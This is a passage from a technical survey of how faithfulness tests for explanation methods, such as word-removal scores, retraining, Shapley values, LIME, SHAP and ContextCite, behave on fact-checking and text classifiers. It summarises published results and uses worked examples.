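They measured the classifier's performance over the whole test set rather than its confidence. They masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with those each method ranked highest, and summarised the results in one number. A lower number is better because it means performance fell sooner. The table gives some of the results for BERT, averaged over five training runs.

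| Ranking | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, combined by L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, combined by mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

On e-SNLI, the best gradient ranking beat LIME by 11 points. In *ERASER*, LIME had scored much higher than gradients on the same dataset, with a comprehensiveness of 0.437 against 0.180.

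The first two rows suggest one possible reason for the disagreement. BERT represents each word by hundreds of numbers, each with its own gradient. To get one score per word, a researcher can average the gradient values or take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging lets positive and negative values cancel out, and here it made the best method no better than random. A result for "gradients" may therefore depend on how the values were combined, a detail readers can easily miss. The two studies also used different classifiers and measures, so this may not fully explain the disagreement.

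LIME's score on e-SNLI had a standard deviation of 10.8 across the five training runs, compared with about 2 for the gradient methods. LIME seems to have explained some copies of BERT much better than others.

On the film reviews, which averaged 835 words, none of the nine methods clearly beat the random ranking for BERT. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that long inputs make explanation harder. They also found that methods with good faithfulness scores didn't necessarily agree well with people, and vice versa.

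### Attention does better in another FEVER test

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, tested two classifiers, BERT and BART, on FEVER. They counted changed verdicts instead of measuring falls in confidence. They defined comprehensiveness as the share of tests in which removing the top words changes the verdict, and sufficiency as the share in which the top words alone give the same verdict. Higher is better for both.

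Word highlights from attention, Shapley values and a gradient method all beat random words on both measures. Attention scored best on comprehensiveness with BERT, and Shapley values scored best with BART.

This seems to contradict *ERASER*, but the tests differ in ways that probably favour attention. Sun and colleagues ranked the words of the claim together with those of the evidence. A method could therefore score well by highlighting "four" in the claim that Crawford has had four marriages, since a verifier can't check the number once the word is removed. That highlight would be faithful to what the verdict depended on, but it wouldn't show that the verifier used the evidence. Their inputs also contained selected evidence rather than a whole page, so a method had less irrelevant text to highlight by mistake.

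Sun and colleagues also tested highlights made of pairs of phrases, one from the claim and one from the evidence. These matched what people marked better than single words did, but they generally had lower comprehensiveness, probably because whole phrases include words that the model doesn't need. Single-word highlights often agreed with people less than random words did. Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people, but LIME was best at both in *ERASER*'s FEVER results.

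### Newer language models

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on FEVER with seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It compared established gradient methods with its own method, GIM, which adjusts the gradients where several parts of the network carry the same information. The table shows comprehensiveness for three of the models.

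| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored best on the small Gemma model and close to zero on the small Qwen model. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave nearly the opposite pattern. A highlighting method that works on one verifier could therefore give nearly useless highlights on another. AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer, and GIM were more consistent. GIM's result on the Gemma model is slightly inflated, because Edin and colleagues chose one of its settings using that model and FEVER.

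The sufficiency scores were less encouraging. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they ranged from 0.51 for GIM, the best result, to 0.76 for DeepLIFT, so the model's confidence dropped considerably even when GIM's highlighted text was kept alone. By these measures, GIM found words that the verdict depended on, but too few to reproduce it.

Edin and colleagues left out LIME and other methods that work by removing words because those methods needed too much computation. They also report no random ranking for these tests. Their results therefore show that GIM usually beats DeepLIFT on FEVER, but not how far either beats chance or whether LIME would still come first.

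## When do removal tests mislead?

Removal tests can mislead in two ways. A verifier's confidence may fall because a text with words missing is unlike anything in its training data, even if those words played no part in the verdict. Its confidence may also stay high after words it did use are removed, because it can predict the verdict from the claim alone. Researchers have proposed several fixes. On text, these have changed the scores and the comparisons between models more than the ranking of highlighting methods for a single model.

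### Damaged inputs

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new copy of the classifier on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of each image therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

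The same objection applies to text, and Fajcik and colleagues raised it against the masker.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection should be more precise. They argue that for one trained model, the cause of the drop in confidence is clear, because replacing the words changed the output, and that how a model trained on text with gaps would have reacted is a question about a different model. They object instead that people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its training data, and on damaged text it may reflect something else.

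One example is a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word leaves just a mask symbol, so every importance score depends on the model's output for that symbol. The symbol never appeared during training, so that output depends largely on chance factors, such as the random values training started from. Two copies of the model trained on the same words could therefore end up with different explanations for the same prediction.

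The damage also depends on how the tester removes the words. Hase and colleagues hid random words in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Replacing words with a mask symbol, or making the network's attention skip them, reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, setting the words' numerical representations to zero reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol. Deleting the words, as in *ERASER*, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than skipping them. Akter et al. (2026) note in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that results on medical images can similarly depend on the replacement values and the order of removal. They treat such scores as one piece of evidence about what a model relies on.

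### Getting the verifier used to gaps

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to include damaged text in training. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps the label but shows only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. On FEVER, they always leave the claim intact.

This made almost no difference to accuracy on intact FEVER documents, which was 89.66% with ordinary training and 89.72% with the damaged copies. It made a large difference to comprehensiveness, given here in percentage points:

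| Method | Ordinary training | Training with damaged copies |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| LIME | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| Random search | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.81 | 13.69 |

Both search methods try many highlights and keep the one with the best score. Random search draws them at random, while parallel local search starts from several random highlights and improves each with small changes. Random search therefore scores much better than a single random highlight would.

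Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the scores easier to raise, because more words can be found whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. If so, about a third of LIME's score came from this effect. The four methods still ranked in the same order.

The fall in comprehensiveness may also have another cause. The damaged copies kept their original labels even when 95% of the evidence was hidden, so training on them rewards a verifier for guessing from the claim. A verifier that has learned to guess this way will lose less confidence when the evidence is removed, which lowers its comprehensiveness for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar text. Testing both verifiers on claims alone would help separate the two explanations.

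### Training a new model after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution that takes more computation, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the parts of every training and test input by importance, replace the top 10%, and train a new model from scratch on the result. They repeat this for larger shares, up to 90%, and compare each new model's accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does.

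One test of feature removal, with and without retraining, used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative. The ranking put the twelve useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as useless features were removed, so this ranking looked informative, but with retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. Suppose a verifier supports the Crawford claim because of the count sentence, and a faithful method highlights that sentence. If the sentence is removed, a retrained verifier can learn to use the divorce sentence instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the test makes the highlighted sentence look unimportant even though the original verifier relied on it.

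Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that the removed information may be redundant. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative, because if a newly trained model can't make up for the loss, the removed input very probably mattered to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the highlight may be poor or the same information may be available elsewhere in the input.

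Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address redundancy by recomputing the ranking after each round of removal and retraining. In their example, a short review calls a film "great" and then adds that the writer "really liked it". Once "great" is removed, a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, so the next round will remove it. The divorce sentence in the Crawford document would be removed in the same way.

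They tested this recursive version of ROAR on eight datasets, none of them for fact-checking. Their summary score is 0 for a method that does only as well as random removal, and higher for more faithful methods. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa but −13.9 with an LSTM. Attention scored 36.5 with the same LSTM. They conclude that no method is best for every model and task.

Retraining can also leak the answer. If a method hides "bad" in negative reviews, a review that still shows "bad" is probably positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues say that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

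A removal test that retrains the model evaluates a type of model rather than one trained copy. This is a serious limitation for explaining why a particular verifier gave a particular verdict. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the problem by training a single model with masked words and then running the recursive test on it without retraining. At each step, it also checks that the masked input still resembles the training data. The result applies to the model people use if developers deploy the version trained with masks.

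### When "not enough information" isn't an option

*ERASER*'s version of FEVER has no claims labeled "not enough info", so when all the evidence is removed, a verifier still has to divide its probability between "supported" and "refuted". Its confidence then depends on the wording of the claim.

The invented figures in the table show how much this can matter. In each row, a verifier gives its verdict a probability of 0.96 when it sees the full document, and the highlight contains all the relevant evidence.

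| Labels | Wording of the claim | Confidence without the highlight | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Favours the verdict | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Two | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Two | Favours the opposite verdict | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Three | Neutral | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The score in the first row is low because of the claim's wording, not because the highlight is bad. An average over a whole dataset depends on both the quality of the highlights and the bias in the claims. This matters less when comparing methods, because they are all tested on the same claims.

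A third label helps only if the verifier has learned when to use it. FEVER's NEI claims have no gold evidence, so developers have to choose some text to pair with them. If that text is mostly off topic, a verifier may learn to answer NEI when the evidence is irrelevant, but not when it is relevant and lacks the decisive detail. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines this problem on the premise that the way developers build NEI examples determines what a verifier can learn from them.

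Recognising insufficient evidence is still difficult for fact-checking models. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second competition on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. A verifier that stays confident after evidence is removed may simply have failed to detect that anything was missing.

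### A score of 0.91 for random words

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that a model can get excellent comprehensiveness scores with useless highlights. They trained a second model to tell whether an input was an intact document, a document with its highlight removed, or a highlight on its own. This is easy because damaged text looks so different, and the second model was right about 91% of the time on FEVER.

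They then wrapped this detector around an ordinary verifier. If the input looks intact, the verifier answers as usual. If the highlight seems to be missing, the wrapper sets the confidence in the original verdict to 0, and if only the highlight seems to be present, it sets the confidence to 1. The highlights were the top 10% of words:

| Highlight on FEVER | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness with the wrapper |
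|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Random words | 0.04 | 0.91 |

The F1 of the verdicts fell only from 90.7 to 90.0, and it didn't change on film reviews or BoolQ. By the usual reading of comprehensiveness, random words with the wrapper were ten times as good as LIME's words without it.

This wrapper proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a verifier treats texts that no user will submit. It doesn't prove that published scores are wrong, because a developer would have to build the wrapper on purpose. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the two measures are unsuitable as benchmarks, because a benchmark score should rise only when a method really improves.

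Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a measure designed to be harder to cheat. EVAL-X gives the highlight to a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked text, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. For each film review, they took a classifier's prediction and highlighted the words most typical of that label, using no other information about the classifier. The evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with a hundred, almost the same as the classifier's own 92.5%. A method can therefore still tailor its highlights to an evaluator trained on masked text.

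### What counts as a high score?

Even an honest score is hard to interpret without knowing the best score possible. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two toy models that each take four inputs:

OR model: output = 0.7 × (A or B) + 0.3 × (C or D)

AND model: output = 0.7 × (A and B) + 0.3 × (C and D)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so both models output 1 when all four inputs are present. The tester removes the inputs one at a time, measures how far the output has fallen from 1 after each removal, and averages the four falls. For the OR model, the best order is A, B, C, D. Removing A changes nothing because B is still there, and the four falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.60. For the AND model, removing A and then C brings the output to zero, so the falls are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.925.

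A perfect ranking therefore scores 0.60 on one model and 0.925 on the other. The Crawford document resembles the OR model because either sentence alone settles the claim, while a claim that needs two sentences together resembles the AND model.

The limits of real models also differ widely. On short Yelp reviews, the best possible comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score:

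normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and a text of eight words has 40,320. For longer texts, a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step estimates the limits. This takes about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, the longest BERT can read.

Rescaling changed the ranking of models far more than the ranking of highlighting methods. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled scores was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared scores across models and may therefore need another look. By the same reasoning, GIM's higher comprehensiveness on Llama 3.1 than on Gemma 2 doesn't show that GIM explained Llama better.

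In fact-checking, however, rescaling can hide the fact that the evidence hardly affected the verdict. If removing all the evidence for a claim lowers a verifier's confidence by only 0.16, a highlight can still get a perfect rescaled score. The rescaled score is useful for choosing a highlighting method, but judging whether the verifier relied on the evidence also requires the original score and its upper limit.

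*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a related correction for language models, which adjusts for the expected loss of information when words are hidden. Highlighting methods spread their scores over the words differently, so a test that hides words according to those scores may remove more information for one method than for another.

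### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a faithfulness test if they already know which of two explanations is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful explanation higher.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, created explanations with a known order of quality by adding increasing amounts of random noise to good ones. Their own test, also called F-Fidelity, first trains the model a little further on randomly masked inputs. It then removes a random part of the highlight instead of all of it, and never removes a larger share of the input than was masked in that training.

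In one experiment on small images, a perfect test's ratings of the explanations would have had a correlation of −1 with the amount of noise in them. The correlation was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.81 for plain removal, and 0.99 for ROAR. Plain removal and ROAR ranked the explanations nearly in reverse order, with the noisiest rated best.

Plain removal worked well on text. With an LSTM classifier, its average correlation at individual removal levels was −1.00 on both film-review sentences and BoolQ, and F-Fidelity could not improve on that. This gives some reassurance about the rankings in *ERASER*, but distinguishing a highlight from a noisier copy of itself is probably easier than distinguishing LIME's highlights from a gradient method's.

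Tests of written explanations have done worse. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed facts in language models so that two versions would give the same answer for different reasons. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it now treats her as a researcher and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. The explanation that mentions a researcher is faithful to the first version but not to the second. A useful test should score the faithful explanation higher in well over half of such pairs.

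The table shows how often four tests did so on simple factual questions. Each test changes the model's written reasoning and measures the effect on its answer.

| Change to the reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 |

Across four tasks and two models, none of the tests beat chance every time. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, beating chance significantly in five of eight cases. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result on Qwen and the worst on Gemma, where the unfaithful explanation usually scored higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that unnatural inputs explain some of the inconsistency, since reasoning that stops mid-sentence may confuse a model regardless of its content. Paraphrasing's better results fit this explanation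 because it leaves the text natural, although its lead over chance was small.

These results show that a faithfulness test can work on one model and fail on another of similar size. But they concern written reasoning, and the questions came without evidence documents, so removal tests of highlighted evidence may not be equally unreliable.

### Changing a fact instead of hiding it

A tester can avoid damaged text by replacing the evidence with a natural sentence that has a different meaning, as in the symmetric FEVER test. VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits, provides many such sentence pairs. In one pair, the older sentence reports that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and the newer one calls this a superstition. The older sentence should support the claim "Spayed animals gain weight", and the newer one should refute it.

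Schuster and colleagues trained a verifier on FEVER and gave it claims with both versions of the evidence. A verifier that ignored the evidence would give the same verdict both times. Theirs changed its verdict in only 56% of cases, and in 86% after they added VitaminC examples to the training data.

A swap can expose a shortcut that a removal test would miss. A verifier might support the Crawford claim whenever the evidence mentions marriage. Removing the count and divorce sentences would lower its confidence, so a highlight of both would score well on comprehensiveness. Replacing "four" with "three" in the count sentence, and changing the divorce sentence to match, would leave the verdict unchanged and show that the number had made no difference.

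The annotators avoided copying exact phrases and values into the claims where possible, so that a verifier couldn't use greater word overlap as a new shortcut for recognising the supporting version. One example is the claim about more than 400 coronavirus cases in Germany.

The results are a little harder to interpret because a verifier may read the evidence and still fail to change its verdict if it can't compare two numbers. The rise to 86% may also come partly from practice with the kinds of edits in the test. Real edits to Wikipedia mostly concern facts that change often, such as quantities, so Schuster and colleagues added invented edits based on FEVER.

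The test measures whether a verdict responds to the evidence, but it doesn't evaluate a highlight. To adapt it for that purpose, researchers could change a fact outside the highlighted words. If the verdict then changed, the highlight would have left out something the verdict depended on.

### Deletions that leave a normal sentence

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), by Atanasova and colleagues, deletes whole grammatical units so that the remaining text is still fluent. Deleting "four times" from the count sentence, for example, leaves "Crawford married", which is grammatical but no longer settles the claim. If a verifier then changes its verdict, the missing information is a more likely cause than strange wording.

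Atanasova and colleagues also asked people whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient, and collected the answers in a dataset called *SufficientFacts*. Ordinary removal tests lack these judgments, so when a verdict stays the same after a deletion, the tester can't tell whether the verifier ignored the deleted words or the remaining evidence was enough. With *SufficientFacts*, the verdict should stay the same if people judged the remaining evidence sufficient, and change to NEI if they didn't.

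The verifiers often disagreed with people, and they noticed some kinds of deletion better than others. Training them on examples made by the same method improved both their recognition of insufficient evidence and their ordinary verdicts, so at least some of the failures came from a lack of suitable training examples.

Like gold evidence, the human answers show what a verifier ought to need, which may differ from what it used.

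## How is credit divided among several pieces of evidence?

When either of two sentences is enough to settle a claim, removing just one doesn't change the verdict, so a test that removes one sentence at a time gives neither any credit. Most methods for dividing credit instead try many combinations of the evidence and average each sentence's effect. Equivalent sentences then share the credit, but the shares depend on how the method averages, and they don't show which sentence the verifier used.

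### Sharing 0.45 between two sentences

Suppose a verifier assigns "supported" a probability of 0.50 when given the Crawford claim alone, and 0.95 when also given the count sentence, the divorce sentence or both. Together, the two sentences raise the probability by 0.45, but removing only one of them leaves it at 0.95.

To calculate Shapley values, the tester adds the sentences one at a time, records how much each raises the probability, and averages over the possible orders:

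| Order | Gain from the count sentence | Gain from the divorce sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Count sentence first | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| Divorce sentence first | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.225 | 0.225 |

With n pieces of evidence, the value of piece i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other pieces. f(S) is the verifier's probability when it sees only the pieces in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the pieces in which exactly those in S come before i.

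*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide revenue among the sources of a summary, and lists the conditions that no other rule satisfies all at once. The Crawford example illustrates three of them. The values add up to the full 0.45, the two interchangeable sentences get equal shares, and a sentence that never changes the probability, such as the one about 1974, would get zero.

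However, Shapley values can hide an important difference. Suppose another claim needs both of its sentences, so the probability stays at 0.50 until the verifier receives both. Whichever sentence comes second gets credit for the whole 0.45 increase, and each sentence's average credit is again 0.225.

| | Gain from one sentence alone | Loss from removing one sentence | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
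| Either sentence is enough | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Both sentences are necessary | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The Shapley values alone don't show whether either sentence is enough by itself or both are needed, but the simpler tests in the other columns do.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose nearly the opposite rule. Their method, RISE, credits a piece only for information about the output that the rest of the text doesn't contain. They worry that a repeated statement can look like several independent sources, which would help an attacker who plants the same instruction in several places. In one of their examples, a person asks the way to a café. Two people say to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the person turns left. They think an explanation should mainly credit the first speaker and give the second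 almost nothing. But they also prove that exact duplicates both get zero, so if the second speaker repeated the first word for word, neither would get any credit. RISE measures which pieces are irreplaceable, and neither sentence in the Crawford document is irreplaceable.

### Fitting contributions to whole sentences

The number of combinations doubles with each piece of evidence, so 20 pieces already have more than a million. Testers therefore use a sample. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, adapted LIME and SHAP, which testers often apply to single words, to whole sentences and table cells. The claim stays the same throughout. The method draws random subsets of the evidence, runs the verifier on the claim with each subset, and finds the numbers that best reproduce the verifier's outputs in this formula:

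prediction ≈ intercept + sum of the contributions of the pieces present

LIME and the usual form of SHAP differ mainly in how they weight each subset in the fit. LIME gives more weight to subsets close to the full evidence. SHAP uses weights that make the fitted contributions equal to the Shapley values, if the sample is large enough.

The intercept is the part of the prediction that the formula doesn't assign to any piece of evidence. It may differ from the effect of the claim's wording for two reasons.

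One problem is that the formula may fit badly. If all four subsets in the Crawford example count equally, the best fit gives each sentence 0.225 and the intercept 0.61, although the verifier's probability without evidence is only 0.50. The formula adds contributions, so it can't represent a case where the second sentence makes no difference once the first is present. With both sentences, it predicts an impossible probability of 1.06. SHAP's weights force the formula to match the verifier's probability exactly when there is no evidence and when all of it is present, which gives an intercept of 0.50.

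The other problem remains even when the fit is perfect. A verifier that leans towards "supported" whatever the claim says would have a high intercept. Because the claim never changes during sampling, the method can't separate the claim's influence from this general leaning. Bussotti and colleagues therefore call the intercept a "claim/baseline component" and warn against treating it as a purely causal effect of the claim.

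### Five verifiers and a lot of irrelevant text

To see whether the contributions distinguish gold evidence from irrelevant text, Bussotti and colleagues used four datasets and added irrelevant evidence to each:

| Dataset | Claims | Irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Complex claims about Wikipedia text and tables | Sentences and table cells from five retrieved documents |
| SciFact | Scientific claims written by experts | Up to 20 sentences from other abstracts |
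| FM2 | Claims that players of an online game wrote to fool each other | Sentences the player hadn't used for the claim |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims, with web evidence as questions and answers | An average of 5.5 weakly related questions and answers |

They tested FEVEROUS both with and without its "not enough information" (NEI) claims, for a total of five test sets. FEVEROUS was also the noisiest dataset. The retriever found only 36% of the gold evidence, and only 7% of what it returned was gold, so some claims had too little evidence for a correct verdict.

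The five verifiers were RoBERTa, GFCE and three language models that are now old: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GFCE is a small network that learns to give verdicts and select evidence at the same time. Bussotti and colleagues prompted each language model to give a verdict together with the evidence for it. They ran LIME and SHAP only on RoBERTa, GFCE and Llama, because hundreds of paid queries per claim would have been impractical for the other two.

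Contributions are numbers, but the gold marks only label evidence as useful or irrelevant, so the researchers chose a cut-off for each combination of dataset, verifier and method, using 100 training claims with gold marks. They picked the cut-off with the highest average of two F1 scores, one for finding useful evidence and one for finding irrelevant evidence, and applied it unchanged to the test claims. They ignored the sign of each contribution, so a sentence could count as useful whichever way it pushed the verdict.

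SHAP did better than LIME in 62% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on F1 for useful evidence and 54% on F1 for irrelevant evidence. These percentages are consistent with 8, 9 and 7 wins out of 13. That is a weak basis for preferring SHAP, because a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 13 tosses about 13% of the time.

The comparison with GFCE was more one-sided. LIME and SHAP beat GFCE's own evidence selector in 13 of 15 comparisons (three measures on each of five test sets). Bussotti and colleagues infer that useful and irrelevant evidence affect GFCE's verdicts differently, but that its selector fails to capture this difference. The cut-off may also have helped LIME and SHAP, since the researchers chose it to maximise two of the three measures.

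Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures. On FEVEROUS, a method that labeled all evidence irrelevant would be right about 93% of the time. A baseline that scored evidence by its word overlap with the claim was nearly as accurate as the other methods in several cases, but it was much worse at finding useful evidence on four of the five test sets.

### Supported unless refuted

On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, most of the contribution to RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts came from gold evidence. For its "supported" verdicts, the median contribution of gold evidence was close to zero, and only the intercept clearly differed from zero. RoBERTa therefore seems to answer "supported" when it finds nothing that refutes the claim, which can't be seen from its accuracy.

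With only two labels, some default is unavoidable, but the pattern was similar in the three-label version, where RoBERTa could have answered NEI. Bussotti and colleagues averaged contributions over several pieces of evidence, which makes evidence look weaker relative to the intercept. They did this for both verdicts, though, so the averaging doesn't easily explain the difference.

The claim's wording might explain it instead, if true claims in the dataset have a recognisable style. A tester could check by giving RoBERTa the claims without any evidence. If it supported nearly all of them, it would be supporting claims by default. If it mostly supported the true ones, it would be using their wording.

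In either case, a highlight beside a "supported" verdict would mislead the user. The sentence with the largest contribution might be excellent evidence for the claim, but RoBERTa would have given the same verdict without it.

Strangely, a single piece of evidence on AVeriTeC often contributed heavily to NEI verdicts from RoBERTa and GFCE, although one would expect more evidence to make that verdict less likely. Bussotti and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few NEI claims for the verifiers to learn the label. Llama's verdicts appeared to draw on more of the evidence, and at least one piece usually contributed substantially. However, the researchers computed Llama's contributions from only 100 samples per claim, compared with 500 for RoBERTa and GFCE, so they treat the Llama results as qualitative.

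### Good selections from models that may not have used them

Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected evidence better than any other system in the comparison, ranking first on accuracy and on F1 for irrelevant evidence in four of the five test sets. This shows that it could recognise relevant sentences, but its verdicts may still have come from parametric knowledge. Bussotti and colleagues caution that the selections don't establish what drove the verdicts, and that the selection scores aren't fully comparable with those of LIME and SHAP.

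The scores for LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness. Both methods measure how the verifier responds to evidence, but comparing their results with gold marks again tests plausibility. If RoBERTa supports claims by default, a faithful explanation should give the gold evidence a contribution near zero, and this test would score that as a failure to find useful evidence.

The cut-off adds to the problem because it depends on the relative size of the contributions, not their absolute size. In GFCE's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts, even the most influential useful piece contributed at most about 0.2 on average. LIME and SHAP could still pick out the gold evidence well, as long as irrelevant evidence contributed even less. Removing evidence or changing a fact in it would be a better check.

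### The same idea for generated text

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to find which sentences led a language model to write a particular statement. If the model misreads a source and writes something false, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, even though that sentence doesn't support the statement.

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and calculates how likely the model is to write the same statement from what remains. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a formula that adds up the sentences' contributions. It then fits the formula with LASSO, a penalty that sets most contributions to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

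Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two kinds of question answering, with the language models Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the statement became. When ContextCite scored sentences using 32 random removals, removing its top sentences lowered the probability at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients, semantic similarity or leaving out one sentence at a time. Attention came close with Llama but did badly with Phi-3-mini.

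ContextCite is close to a version of LIME in which every subset counts equally. In the ContextCite paper's comparison, these equal weights identified more influential sentences than SHAP's weights, especially with few samples. SHAP had a small lead over LIME in the fact-checking experiment, but that experiment measured agreement with people and used a different weighting for LIME, so the two results don't contradict each other.

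With 32 removals, an explanation takes about 32 times as much computation as the original response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation with a method called AT2. A language model has many attention heads, and the attention weights of some heads indicate which text the model used much better than those of others. AT2 runs random removals on a set of training examples to learn how much to count each head. For a new response, it combines the heads' attention weights without removing anything, and it performs about as well as methods that do many removals. Attention weights can therefore help explain a response, provided that removal tests have first identified which heads are reliable.

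*TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to individual words, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents. According to *TracLLM* (2025), estimates of these values from a few random orders are inaccurate, while using many orders is very slow for long texts.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of this computation by having a language model rate how well each source supports each point in an answer. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set. If two sources are rated 0.9 and 0.6, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. This may be a fair way to pay publishers, but the ratings measure support, so they can't show which source influenced the answer.

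### When a fact appears many times

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite's formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the response would change only if all of them were missing. In the Crawford example, the rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.95 is an increase of 2.94 in log-odds. The table, which ignores the LASSO penalty, shows how quickly each sentence's share of that increase falls as more sentences can settle the claim on their own.

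| Sentences that each settle the claim | Shapley value of each | Equal-weight fit, each | Equal-weight fit, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

With five such sentences, any one of them affects the verdict only when the other four are missing, which happens in one of every 16 random subsets. The LASSO penalty could then reduce all five contributions to zero, although the verdict depends entirely on their content.

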